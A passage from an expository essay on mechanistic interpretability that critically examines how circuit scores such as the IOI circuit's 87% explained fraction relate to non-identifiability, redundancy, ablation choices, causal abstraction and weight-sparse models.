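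If we measure logit difference instead, a single part explains only 33% and the full set is the only circuit that scores 100%. A more demanding metric can therefore sometimes single out one circuit. But in the earlier example of $\sin(x) + \sin(x) - \sin(x)$, either positive part alone gives exactly the model's output, so both score the same on any metric.

In real models, too, different circuits can perform well on the same task. Wang and colleagues considered a simpler, "naive" IOI circuit that also scored well. Seth and colleagues ran six search methods on the same task in GPT-2 small and got noticeably different parts. They compared the 15 highest-ranked parts from each method with 15 heads from the published circuit. Integrated attribution found 60% of the published heads, and its parts recovered 100% of performance when the ablation used activations from corrupted prompts. Contextual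 decomposition found none of the published heads, and 12 of its 15 parts were MLPs, but those 15 parts recovered 89% of performance with the same ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

The second result may be compatible with Wang and colleagues' explanation of the same behaviour, although it looks completely different. They left all twelve MLPs running when they measured the 87%, so their test included the MLPs that contextual decomposition ranks highly. A list of important MLPs and a list of important heads can both be right. The toolkit's settings also keep about 70% of a model's parts, so the full circuit is much larger than the 15 parts in the comparison and may include some of the published heads lower in the ranking.

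In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard describe the general problem as non-identifiability, meaning that several incompatible explanations can meet the usual criteria equally well, so the data can't identify a single right one. They made this argument earlier, with a fourth author, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). The 2026 paper measures how much a circuit changes when researchers repeat the search under slightly different conditions.

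### Repeating the search

Méloux and colleagues used attribution methods to search for circuits for IOI, subject–verb agreement and the greater-than task in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index $J$, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. When two circuits are the same size, the fraction of each circuit's edges that also appear in the other is $2J/(1+J)$, so an index of 0.5 means they share two-thirds of their edges.

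To simulate collecting other prompts, they drew 100 new datasets from the original one, with some prompts repeated and others missing, and reran the whole search on each. They also tried fresh datasets and reworded prompts.

| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Shared edges, if sizes are equal | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from the same dataset | 0.561 | 72% | 44% |
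| New dataset of the same kind | 0.790 | 88% | 30% |
| Prompts reworded | 0.799 | 89% | 15% |

Resampling the prompts typically replaced more than a quarter of a circuit's edges. For GPT-2 small, the overlaps sometimes formed separate clusters, which suggests the search was switching between a few distinct circuits. The Llama models gave less stable results than GPT-2 small.

Resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than using new ones, which is strange. A new dataset has its own sampling variation, so it should change the circuits at least as much if the datasets are the same size. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges vary with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts, but this doesn't explain why new prompts would have less sampling noise. The last row isn't fully comparable, because they did not reword the subject–verb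 prompts.

Part of the instability comes from the model rather than the search. For IOI in GPT-2 small, each edge's effect varied across prompts even when measured exactly, with a standard deviation often about half the average effect. The quick gradient estimates varied more, with a standard deviation often larger than the average. With estimates that noisy, edges near the cut-off will move in and out of the circuit by chance.

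Changing the search settings had the largest effect. For the instruction-trained Llama model, seven combinations of settings each produced a circuit, which was compared with the most typical of the seven. The lowest index on IOI was 0.071, where a nine-edge circuit shared one edge with the six-edge typical circuit. On the greater-than task, circuits of 10 and 28 edges shared three edges, an index of 0.086, and both disagreed with the model on about 20% of prompts.

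The greater-than result is weak evidence that different circuits can have equal scores, because the circuits are poor. All seven IOI circuits disagreed with the model on 69% to 82% of prompts. On the greater-than task, six of the seven circuits had an error of 19% or 20%, regardless of their size and edges. We would expect this if the circuits contributed little and the ablated model supplied most of the answers. Unstable results from such poor circuits aren't evidence that good circuits are unstable.

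Seth and colleagues found much more stable circuits, with an average index between 0.80 and 0.92 over three samples of prompts. But their circuits keep about 70% of the model's parts. Two random selections of that size would already have an index of about

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.7}{0.7 + 0.7 - 0.7 \times 0.7} \approx 0.54$$

whereas two random circuits of 20 edges would share almost nothing. If we rescale so that 0 is chance and 1 is complete overlap, the range from 0.80 to 0.92 becomes roughly 0.6 to 0.8. A stability figure therefore needs the same context as an explained fraction: the size of the circuit and what chance would give.

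The Jaccard index also gives every edge equal weight. Méloux and colleagues point out that a circuit could have a stable core while its minor parts change, and that their figures wouldn't show this. They recommend that researchers routinely resample their prompts and report how much the circuit and its error vary.

### A vague question or several right answers

One response to rival circuits is that the researchers didn't ask a precise enough question. Mueller and colleagues agree with Miller and colleagues that the experimental choices help define the task, so searches run with different choices can be expected to find different circuits. The example with three equal parts supports this, since the tie disappears once we decide that the size of the logit difference matters. The seven settings in the Llama experiment included different kinds of replacement, which may explain some of the disagreement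 between them.

A more precise question can still leave ties. If two parts are exact duplicates and either is enough on its own, no choice of metric or prompts will make one score higher than the other. Circuits also changed when Méloux and colleagues resampled their prompts, even with the same task and settings. Much of that change is probably estimation error, which more prompts would reduce, so it isn't good evidence that there are several right answers.

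The other response is to accept the rival circuits as equally valid descriptions. Méloux and colleagues lean towards this view and suggest that a search should produce a probability distribution over circuits instead of a single circuit. This makes sense if the claim is only that a subgraph can reproduce the score, since many subgraphs can do that. It is much less convincing if the claim is that the model uses a particular route. Two circuits that share no parts may both be able to name Mary even though the intact model relies on only one of them, as with the backup module that takes over only when the main one fails. Equal scores are compatible with the model using either one circuit or both, so finding out which requires experiments on the intact model.

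The score alone therefore supports "a circuit that explains 87%" but not "the circuit that explains 87%". Researchers with several good candidate circuits can at least check what they share. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the edges that most circuits shared recovered nearly all of the performance. If those edges had recovered little, that would have been much stronger evidence that the circuits really were different.

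## Whether the intact model relies on the circuit

A high explained fraction is not enough to show that the intact model uses the circuit, though researchers often treat it as evidence of this. The fraction is measured on a damaged model, and a network can have more than one way of getting the answer, so the conclusion needs separate evidence.

### Two routes to one answer

Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem using a model that contains two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$. The circuits run in parallel, share no parts, and feed into an OR, so either one is enough to produce the right answer.

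| Circuits left running | Score |
|---|---|
| $C_1$ and $C_2$ (the intact model) | 100% |
| $C_1$ only | 100% |
| $C_2$ only | 100% |
| neither | 0% |

A researcher who finds only $C_1$ can truthfully report that it explains 100% of performance. But the intact model uses both circuits, and removing $C_1$ would leave the behaviour unchanged.

The survey by Barez and colleagues distinguishes causal sufficiency from causal necessity. A circuit is sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when activations from a corrupted prompt replace everything outside it, and necessary if ablating it degrades the behaviour. An explained fraction measures only sufficiency. In the example, $C_1$ is sufficient but not necessary, while the two circuits together are both sufficient and necessary. The survey adds that strict necessity and sufficiency are often hard to achieve in real models, because many behaviours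 depend on several redundant pathways.

Searching for small circuits makes the problem worse. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes three ways in which edges can combine. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums them. The best small circuit then depends on what the researcher wants it to do:

| Gate | Edges needed to keep the behaviour | Edges to remove to stop it |
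|---|---|---|
| AND | all | one |
| OR | one | all |
| ADDER | all | all |

A search that rewards a high score and a small circuit will therefore keep one edge of each OR gate and throw away the others. It may discard a route that the intact model uses every time.

### Backup heads

The Backup Name Movers make part of the IOI circuit behave something like an OR gate. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Movers, which copy "Mary" to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

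"Interpretability in the Wild" identified the eight backup heads by repeating its search in the damaged model. Four behave much like ordinary Name Movers, but the other four vary. For example, two attend equally to both names, and one attends more to the first "John" than to "Mary". The Negative Name Movers also lowered the right name's score less than before, and one began to raise it.

So the intact model can rely on a part even if removing that part does little harm. A part can also matter in a damaged model while doing little in the intact one. Wang and colleagues say the Backup Name Movers do not normally move "Mary" to the output, so eight of the 26 heads in the published circuit are there because of what they do after other heads are removed.

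Researchers have since found similar compensation in other models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) studied how language models recall facts and found that knocking out one attention layer increased another layer's effect. This is surprising because no layers are knocked out in normal use. The paper also raises the question of whether the layer that has the effect in the intact network is responsible for the output, or the parts that compensate once it is gone. For a claim about what the intact model relies on, the answer has to be the layer that was knocked out.

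*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect for individual heads in Pythia-1B over a million tokens of ordinary training text. For many heads in the later layers, the rest of the model partly compensated for the head's removal. The damage from removing a head therefore tends to understate the head's contribution, by an amount that varies between heads.

The cause is still disputed. Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout during training had made the model robust to missing parts. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), later work traced some of the repair to layer norm and some to a small number of neurons. Layer norm rescales the residual stream, so removing one contribution can increase the effect of the others.

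*Every Ablation Is a Dose* proposes that much of what looks like repair is present before any damage. In the intact model, some heads, which the paper calls counterweights, work against the answer through what it describes as a standing connection. As an invented example, suppose the Name Movers add 4 to the logit difference, counterweights that respond to the Name Movers subtract 3, and other heads add 2.5, for a total of 3.5. If we remove the Name Movers, the counterweights have nothing to respond to and the total is 2.5. The loss is only 1, although the Name Movers contributed 4 and no backup took over.

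On this account, a small drop isn't even evidence that the model has a second route.

### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues' completeness test compares the circuit $C$ with the model $M$ after removing the same set $K$ of circuit parts from both. For every possible $K$, the incompleteness score

$$\left|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\right|$$

should be small. If $K$ is empty, this is just the gap behind the 87%.

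The test detects the error in the two-route example. If we take $C_1$ as the circuit and remove all of it, the circuit scores 0%, while the model still scores 100% because it has $C_2$. A circuit made of both $C_1$ and $C_2$ passes, because any removal affects it and the model equally.

Nobody can test every $K$, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tested ten random subsets, whole classes of heads such as all the Name Movers, and subsets found by a greedy search. At each step, the search drew ten heads at random from those still in the circuit and removed one. Wang and colleagues say the search aims to maximize the incompleteness score, but the algorithm in their appendix removes the head that most changes the circuit's own score.

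The random subsets and the whole classes gave small gaps, which suggested that the circuit was complete. The greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the intact model's logit difference, which matches the explained fraction only by coincidence. One of the sets it found contains four heads: a Negative Name Mover, an Induction head and both Previous Token heads. The sets mix heads from different classes, and Wang and colleagues couldn't say what they had in common.

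Removing a whole class may not have been so harmless either, judging by the paper's other numbers. Removing the three Name Movers should lower the intact model's logit difference by 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.38. The appendix table gives 2.11 for the circuit after the same removal, which would be a gap of 1.27, more than a third of the original logit difference. The comparison is rough, because the same table implies a lower score for the complete circuit than the main text does.

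The strongest evidence against relying on the explained fraction comes from a simpler, "naive" circuit that Wang and colleagues built for comparison. It has only 13 of the 26 heads, leaving out all the Backup and Negative Name Movers, two of the Induction heads and one Duplicate Token head.

| | Published circuit | Naive circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 26 | 13 |
| Gap from the intact model's 3.56 | 0.46 | 0.1 |
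| Gap as a share of 3.56 | 13% | 3% |
| Random subsets and whole classes removed | small gaps | much larger gaps |
| Greedy search | large gaps | similarly large gaps |

The circuit with half the heads scores closer to the intact model, probably because leaving out the Negative Name Movers raises its score enough to offset the loss from leaving out heads that help. Someone who chose between these circuits by faithfulness alone would pick the smaller one, which lacks two heads known to push against the correct answer in the intact model.

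The completeness test favours the published circuit only with the easier ways of choosing $K$. Under the greedy search, both circuits fail about equally badly. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* expects a circuit that is both faithful and complete to be relatively unique, but the IOI circuit does not yet meet both conditions.

A complete circuit may also have to include parts that the intact model doesn't use. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) points out that a part may affect the behaviour only after the main circuit has been removed. If the circuit left out such parts, the model would recover from damage that the circuit couldn't. The paper therefore suggests that the weaker pair of sufficiency and necessity may be more useful. But $C_1$ in the two-route example fails the necessity test even though the intact model runs it on every input. None of these tests, alone or together, picks out exactly the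 parts that the intact model relies on.

The last of Wang and colleagues' criteria, minimality, guards against useless parts. Removing a redundant part from a circuit may have no effect while its substitute is present. So for each part $v$, they looked for some set $K$ of other parts such that removing $v$ makes a difference once $K$ has gone:

$$\left|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\right|$$

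All 26 heads passed, meaning that removing each one changed the score by at least 1% of the intact logit difference, which is a low threshold. Two of the Backup Name Movers pass because, once the other heads that write names to the output are gone, removing either one lowers the circuit's score from 0.45 to 0.41. One of the three main Name Movers passes even though removing it raises the circuit's score from 1.91 to 2.11, because the formula ignores the sign. Since the heads are removed from the circuit, the test shows only that each one has an effect in an already ablated model, not that it matters in the intact one.

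### Misranking

Even without redundancy, ablating the rest of the model gives the circuit inputs it would never receive in the intact model. Geng and colleagues call this context distortion.

Suppose part P is right on every prompt, but only when its output is multiplied by a signal from elsewhere in the model, which equals 1 on every prompt. Part R needs no such signal and is right on 80% of prompts. The intact model outputs P's answer. Zero ablation sets the signal to 0, so a circuit containing only P fails, while one containing only R scores 80%. Resample ablation leaves the signal at 1, so the P circuit scores 100%. The two circuits are the same size, but zero ablation favours R even though the intact model uses P.

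Geng and colleagues looked for reversals of this kind in real circuits. Write $F$ for a circuit's faithfulness, which in their main tests is the negative of its KL divergence from the model. Write $Q$ for how often the circuit gives the model's answer on new prompts under resample ablation. (For the greater-than task, $Q$ counts correct answers instead.) Faithfulness misranks a pair of equally large circuits, $B$ and $W$, if

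$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{but}\quad F(W) > F(B)$$

Their first experiment used no search method. They took published circuits and replaced some of the parts with others from outside the circuit, from a single part up to 75% of the circuit, with 30 random versions at each size. For IOI, the published circuit had a $Q$ of 99%. Swapping one of its 963 edges barely changed that, while swapping 20% lowered it to an average of 66%. So $Q$ does respond to damage, which is a reasonable check on the metric.

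They then compared the edited circuits with one another. This table gives the share of pairs that faithfulness misranked when they measured it with each kind of ablation:

| Task | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

Random choice would misrank about half of the pairs, and zero ablation did slightly worse than that on the greater-than task. The circuits it wrongly ranked higher had a $Q$ about 26 percentage points lower, on average, than the other circuit in the pair. It also ranked an edited circuit above the published one in 100 of 180 comparisons. No kind of ablation is always the worst, though, since mean ablation did more harm than zero ablation on IOI.

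The misranking rates of 16% to 18% given earlier come from the second experiment, which used circuits from four automatic search methods on the same four tasks. For KL divergence under resample ablation, the rate ranged from 13.2% to 24.4%, depending on the method:

| Search method | Misranked pairs | Average loss of $Q$ in those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| Integrated attribution | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
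| Testing edges one at a time | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Training a mask over the edges | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

These rates are higher than in the first experiment, but the losses are small. Each circuit was tested on 100 prompts with three sets of replacement activations, so on most tasks $Q$ is calculated from 300 answers, and one answer changes it by a third of a point. The median loss among the misranked pairs was 0.67 points, or two answers out of 300. Geng and colleagues set no minimum difference for counting a pair, so some of the "better" circuits may be better only by luck. A $Q$ of 98% has a standard error of about 0.8 to 1.4 points on such a test, although using the same prompts for both circuits makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

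Under resample ablation, 36 of the 959 misranked pairs involved a loss of at least five points. Those 36 are 0.7% of all the pairs compared. Under zero ablation, the share is almost 10%. A researcher choosing among circuits from a good search method therefore risks little from a misranking under resample ablation, but considerably more under zero ablation.

### Restoring the original inputs

To test whether context distortion causes the reversals, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs from the second experiment. That experiment also included ten small models with built-in mechanisms, and half the pairs came from these. Each pair had to differ in $Q$ by at least half a point and be misranked on two separate sets of prompts. The researchers then restored some of the intact model's signals on connections outside the circuits, left the circuits unchanged, and measured faithfulness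 again.

For each case, they tried up to 50 random selections of connections, ten at each of five sizes. They counted a case as repaired if at least one selection gave the better circuit the better faithfulness score on both sets of prompts. They repaired 96 of the 100 cases.

This is unsurprising when the restoration is large, because a circuit that receives most of its inputs from the intact model is close to being the intact model. But 60 cases also had a repair at the smallest size, which typically restored the inputs to a single part of the model, with 17 connections. A few outside signals can evidently change which of two circuits looks better. Realistic replacements didn't prevent this, since 49 of the 50 cases from resample ablation were repairable even though every replacement activation came from a real prompt.

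The figure of 96 is weaker evidence about the cause. If each of ten selections at a given size had an independent 50% chance of repairing a ranking, at least one would succeed in 99.9% of cases. Requiring the same selection to work on new prompts rules out repairs that fit only the first set of prompts, but not selections that happen to favour one circuit on any prompts. Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls. An informative control would apply the same restorations to pairs that faithfulness had ranked correctly and count how many rankings became wrong. If many did, the experiment would show that rankings are fragile, and the claim that the original inputs favour the better circuit would have little support.

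The 96% figure is also not an estimate for misrankings in general, because the 100 cases were chosen to be persistent and to cover all the tasks.

### Which circuit is really better

The definition of "better" is the paper's most serious weakness for anyone interested in mechanisms. $Q$ is measured by running a circuit with everything else replaced by activations from other prompts, so it is also an ablation measure and has the same context distortion that the paper warns about. The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% on the greater-than task comes from comparing faithfulness under zero ablation with a ranking made under resample ablation. It shows that the two methods disagree badly about which circuits are good, but not that resample ablation is right. A $Q$ measured under zero ablation might well have made zero ablation look like the reliable method.

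We can check $Q$ on the ten models with built-in mechanisms, because their true circuits are known. On nine of them, integrated attribution found circuits of the same size with a higher average $Q$ than the true circuit, and on the tenth the averages were equal. On one model, all four search methods found circuits that scored above the true circuit's 97.8%. The differences are small, and the true circuits as tested include every outgoing connection of each part, some of which the mechanism may not need. Even so, $Q$ can rank other circuits above the true one, so we can't use it to determine which circuit the model relies on.

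Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's outputs without recovering its mechanism, and they claim only that the explained fraction fails to rank circuits by behaviour. The evidence for that narrower claim is good. Two sensible ways of scoring a circuit's behaviour can disagree, sometimes by a lot, even when the circuits are the same size. A higher explained fraction is therefore weak evidence that one candidate is closer than another to what the intact model does. The experiments don't measure how often the higher-scoring circuit is the wrong mechanism.

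### Evidence from the intact model

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that if ablating a circuit changes the model's behaviour, that is evidence about the effect of that particular ablation on the tested prompts. They treat the stronger claim, that the circuit is a key mediator of the behaviour, as a claim about what would have happened on the same prompt under a different intervention. They consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

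That seems too pessimistic for a neural network, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt while changing only one activation. The difficulty is deciding which change amounts to the model not using the circuit. But experiments that leave most of the model intact avoid most of the context distortion, and Wang and colleagues ran several.

Path patching is designed to keep backup heads from interfering. It replaces a head's output with its output from a matching ABC sentence, freezes every other head at its original output, and lets the MLPs and layer norms run as usual. Because the frozen heads can't take over, any drop in the logit difference reflects what the patched head was contributing before the change. Patching the three Name Movers caused large drops, although knocking them all out with the other heads free to respond had reduced the logit difference by only 5%.

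Path patching gives better evidence than the 87% figure that the intact model uses the Name Movers. It works because the heads' contributions to the output add up. If two heads fed into an OR gate earlier in the model, changing either one alone would have no effect, and path patching would miss both.

Wang and colleagues also tested the four S-Inhibition heads, which steer the Name Movers away from "John". They replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from a sentence in which Mary and John had swapped roles, and let the later parts of the model respond normally. The logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred the wrong name almost as strongly as it had preferred the right one. If much of the correct information had bypassed these heads, some of the preference for "Mary" should have survived. The replacement outputs may have overridden a weaker route, so the experiment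 doesn't prove that the four heads are the only ones that matter. It does show that their outputs determine the answer in an otherwise intact model, which an explained fraction can't show.

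## Whether a score can show how the model works

Papers on circuits rarely stop at a percentage. Wang and colleagues present their work as an explanation of how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects, and the 87% is part of their evidence for it. Written out, the argument from a score to an understanding of the model has four premises:

1. The circuit has a high score.
2. The subgraph reproduces the quantity that the researchers measured.
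3. The intact model relies on that subgraph.
4. The roles that the researchers give to its parts are right.

If all four are true, we know how the model does the task, at least on prompts like those in the test. A high score establishes that the subgraph reproduces the measured quantity under the stated ablation and on the stated prompts. Because of redundancy and context distortion, it doesn't establish that the intact model relies on the subgraph. It supports claims about the components' roles even less, since the usual score doesn't depend on those roles at all.

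### The same score for any labels

The test behind the 87% uses only the list of heads and positions, so changing the descriptions of what the heads do can't change the result. Wang and colleagues sort the heads into seven classes and describe what each class does. The seven descriptions can be assigned to the seven classes in 7! = 5,040 ways, and all of them score 87%, including one in which the Previous Token heads write the answer and the Name Movers look for repeated names.

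Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, puts this more exactly. Write $R$ for the claim that the roles are right and $s$ for the score. Then

$$\frac{P(R \mid s)}{P(\neg R \mid s)} = \frac{P(s \mid R)}{P(s \mid \neg R)} \cdot \frac{P(R)}{P(\neg R)}$$

For a fixed list of heads and positions, the score is the same whether the roles assigned to the heads are right or wrong. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the score doesn't change the odds that those roles are right.

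A high score is weak evidence that the ideas behind the search for a circuit were sound. Wang and colleagues used their ideas about the heads' roles to help find the heads, so the list wasn't fixed in advance. For example, they looked for Previous Token heads because they suspected that another group were Induction heads, which need Previous Token heads to work. If their ideas had been badly wrong, they would probably have looked in the wrong places and ended up with a worse circuit. The evidence is weak because automatic searches find high-scoring circuits without any idea of what the parts do.

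Better evidence for the roles comes from experiments that could have contradicted a particular label. The Name Movers put an average of 59% of their attention on the right name. Wang and colleagues also calculated what these heads would output if they attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. A head that detected verbs would be unlikely to pass this test.

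There is less evidence for the other roles. When Wang and colleagues ran the model on repeated sequences of random tokens, two of the three Duplicate Token heads attended strongly to the earlier copy of the current token, but the third did not. They say they lacked time for further checks, such as whether the weights of these heads compare tokens and copy positions. They also did not investigate how the Induction heads produce the signal that the circuit supposedly takes from them. The fourth premise is therefore much better supported for some heads than for others, which a single percentage for the whole circuit can't show.

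### What causal scrubbing can tell apart

In causal scrubbing the interpretation does affect the score, because it determines which activations the researchers may swap. The group that tried the method on small artificial programs showed this with a program that adds four digits from left to right:

$$((x_0 + x_1) + x_2) + x_3$$

They tested 24 hypotheses, one for each order in which the program might add the digits. The correct order had no error, and neither did the order with $x_0$ and $x_1$ swapped, which gives the same intermediate sums. Hypotheses that got more of the intermediate sums wrong had larger errors. An ordinary explained fraction would be 100% for all 24, since they all involve the same parts.

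Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two hypotheses that give a part the same output on every test input. Its developers illustrate this with a program that takes two numbers from 1 to 9 and checks whether $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$. The hypothesis that the program checks whether $x_0 > x_1$ gets a perfect score because both descriptions permit exactly the same swaps, even though the program actually compares the reciprocals.

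The two checks always agree on numbers from 1 to 9, but they disagree on −1 and 1. The program outputs "yes" because 1/(−1) is less than 1/1, while the hypothesis implies "no" because −1 is not greater than 1. Someone who trusted the hypothesis because of its perfect score would predict the wrong output for this new case.

"Causal Scrubbing" acknowledges this limit. The method lets researchers replace any function with another that has the same outputs, and the paper accepts that the replacement could even be a lookup table, which explains nothing. One of the method's inventors argued that a more specific hypothesis can do better. For example, a hypothesis that divides sorting into separate steps will fail the test if the model sorts in some other way. That's correct, but the test still can't show how the model carries out each step, because it can test roles only down to the size of the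 parts named in the hypothesis.

The IOI work contains an example of two descriptions that fit the same sentences. The Name Movers might attend less to "John" because of a signal from earlier heads about the name itself or about its position. Either signal would lead to "Mary" on an ordinary IOI sentence. Wang and colleagues constructed inputs on which the two signals conflict and found that both had an effect, but position mattered more. So "remove any name that occurs twice" summarizes the result fairly but is somewhat misleading as a description of the mechanism.

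### Interchange interventions

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a network. The theory is meant to avoid "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with the network's internal workings. It covers circuit analysis and causal scrubbing as special cases. It treats circuit analysis as a test of a high-level model with only three variables, too few to represent seven different roles.

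The theory's central experiment is the interchange intervention, which gives part of the network the value it would have had on another input. Consider a task with two pairs of objects. The right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. A natural algorithm first decides whether the first pair matches, then whether the second pair matches, and finally compares the two results. Suppose a researcher claims that certain neurons store the result for the second pair, and tests this with two inputs:

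| | First pair | Second pair | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | match | match | yes |
| Source input | match | differ | no |

The researcher runs the network on the base input but sets those neurons to their activations from the source input. If the claim is right, the network now outputs "no", as if the second pair did not match. If the neurons stored the result for the first pair, the network would still output "yes", because the first pair matches in both inputs.

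Here, swapping the labels changes the prediction and therefore the score. The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of such experiments in which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. One such experiment on the IOI circuit replaced the S-Inhibition heads' outputs with those from a sentence with the roles reversed. The answer flipped, as the heads' claimed role implied it should, which is better evidence for that role than the 87%.

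Networks often don't store a variable in neurons of its own. Researchers therefore apply an invertible function $\phi$, called an alignment map, to the activations, swap some of the resulting numbers, and then undo the function:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\phi(h_{\text{base}}),\, \phi(h_{\text{source}}))\big)$$

They find $\phi$ by training it until the swaps have the effects that the algorithm implies. For a network that had learned the task with two pairs, $\phi$ only needed to be a rotation of the activations. But because $\phi$ is trained to make the algorithm fit, a good fit may not show that the network uses that algorithm.

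### When any algorithm fits any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed that the worry is justified. They proved that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, every algorithm that solves a task fits every network perfectly, under five assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
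- every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, the map can compute the algorithm itself, so the network only has to keep inputs distinct and be able to produce every output. Since no two inputs share the same activations, $\phi$ can in effect identify the input and calculate whatever the algorithm would have. Since every output can be reached from some activations, $\phi^{-1}$ can always return ones that make the network give the algorithm's answer.

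This also happens with maps that researchers can train. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters on IOI sentences. Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was the first or second person mentioned. The algorithm then outputs the other person's name. With a non-linear map, interchange accuracy reached 100% even in models with random weights, which had never been trained and so had not learned to identify an indirect object.

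The largest model began to learn the task at about step 3,000 of training. The most powerful map scored close to 100% at every stage, including before any training. Linear maps came close to perfect only once the model had finished training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's.

One response is to allow only linear maps, to which the theorem doesn't apply. But this assumes that models store information linearly, and how they store it is something researchers also want to find out. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even they can learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps if there is good reason to expect linear storage. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh the map's complexity against its accuracy, and nobody has a principled way to do that.

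Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that such a network does implement every one of these algorithms in a minimal sense. Someone with the right map could control the network exactly as each algorithm implies, even if the map is extremely complicated. But they deny that implementing an algorithm in this sense makes it a good explanation.

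They argue that a good explanation should help people predict what a system will do in unobserved cases. If a child solves the two-pair task by judging sameness, then a child who has seen only shapes and faces should also manage with arrows pointing up and down. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear maps to locate variables inside models and found that this helped predict the models' behaviour on changed versions of a task. For example, a question about whether a price lies between two numbers might give the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

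One of Sutter and colleagues' experiments supports this reply. When they trained a map on IOI sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, its accuracy was low. The 100% results also came from sentences that the maps had not seen, so testing on new sentences is not strict enough unless they change something that the map could have memorised.

This position is sensible, but accepting it means giving up the idea that interchange accuracy alone can establish the roles. The score is almost no evidence for them when the map is unrestricted, and when the map is restricted, its value as evidence depends on an assumption about how the model stores information. The rest of the evidence has to come from predictions about new inputs.

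### Predicting mistakes on IOI

Wang and colleagues did make such a prediction. According to their explanation, GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting which name occurs twice. They therefore added a sentence that repeats the other name, such as "Mary had a good day", just before John gives his gift. As a control, they added the same sentence with "John" in place of "Mary".

| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name ranked above the right one |
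|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the giver (control) | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the receiver | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The model made the predicted mistake far more often, and the control rules out the explanation that any extra sentence would have this effect. The prediction came entirely from the description of the mechanism, and nobody could have derived it from the 87% figure.

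But the model made fewer errors than it would have by following the three-step algorithm. As on the DoubleIO prompts, the algorithm has no name left to output, so a model that followed it would have a logit difference near zero. GPT-2 small still favored the right name, with a logit difference of 1.23, about a third of its usual 3.55. Wang and colleagues say they don't fully understand what happens on these prompts.

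They also concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. A person who had never looked inside the model could have guessed that it prefers the name it has seen less often. The right name appears once and the wrong one twice in the original sentences, once and three times in the control, and twice each in the last row, so this guess gives the right ordering for all three rows. The experiment supports the idea that repetition matters, but it is little evidence that these heads detect repetition the way Wang and colleagues describe.

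### Weight-sparse transformers

A more convincing prediction comes from the small models that Gao and colleagues trained at OpenAI. In the sparsest of these, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections to trace. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing some Python code.

For each task, they found a circuit by training an on/off switch for every node. The training minimises a combination of task loss and circuit size, and nodes that are off take their average activation. They looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those found by the same method in ordinary, dense models with a similar loss on their training data. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

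Such a circuit can be small enough to describe completely. The one that closes a string with the right quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in an early MLP is active on both kinds of opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model outputs. The description of each step is a claim about premise 4, and Gao and colleagues checked their descriptions by changing activations by hand.

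Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It works in three steps:

1. Each opening bracket activates a detector.
2. An attention head averages the detector's value over all the tokens so far. The model treats this average as the depth of nesting.
3. A second head checks whether the average is above a threshold. If it is, the model closes two brackets.

An average is a poor way to count, because it falls as the text gets longer. Suppose a nested list has 2 opening brackets among 40 tokens, and a flat list has 1 among 10. The averages are 0.05 and 0.1, so the nested list looks shallower than the flat one. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would stop closing long nested lists correctly. They tested the whole model, not only the pruned circuit, and it did fail on longer lists. If the model counts by averaging, stray opening brackets earlier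 in the text should also mislead it.

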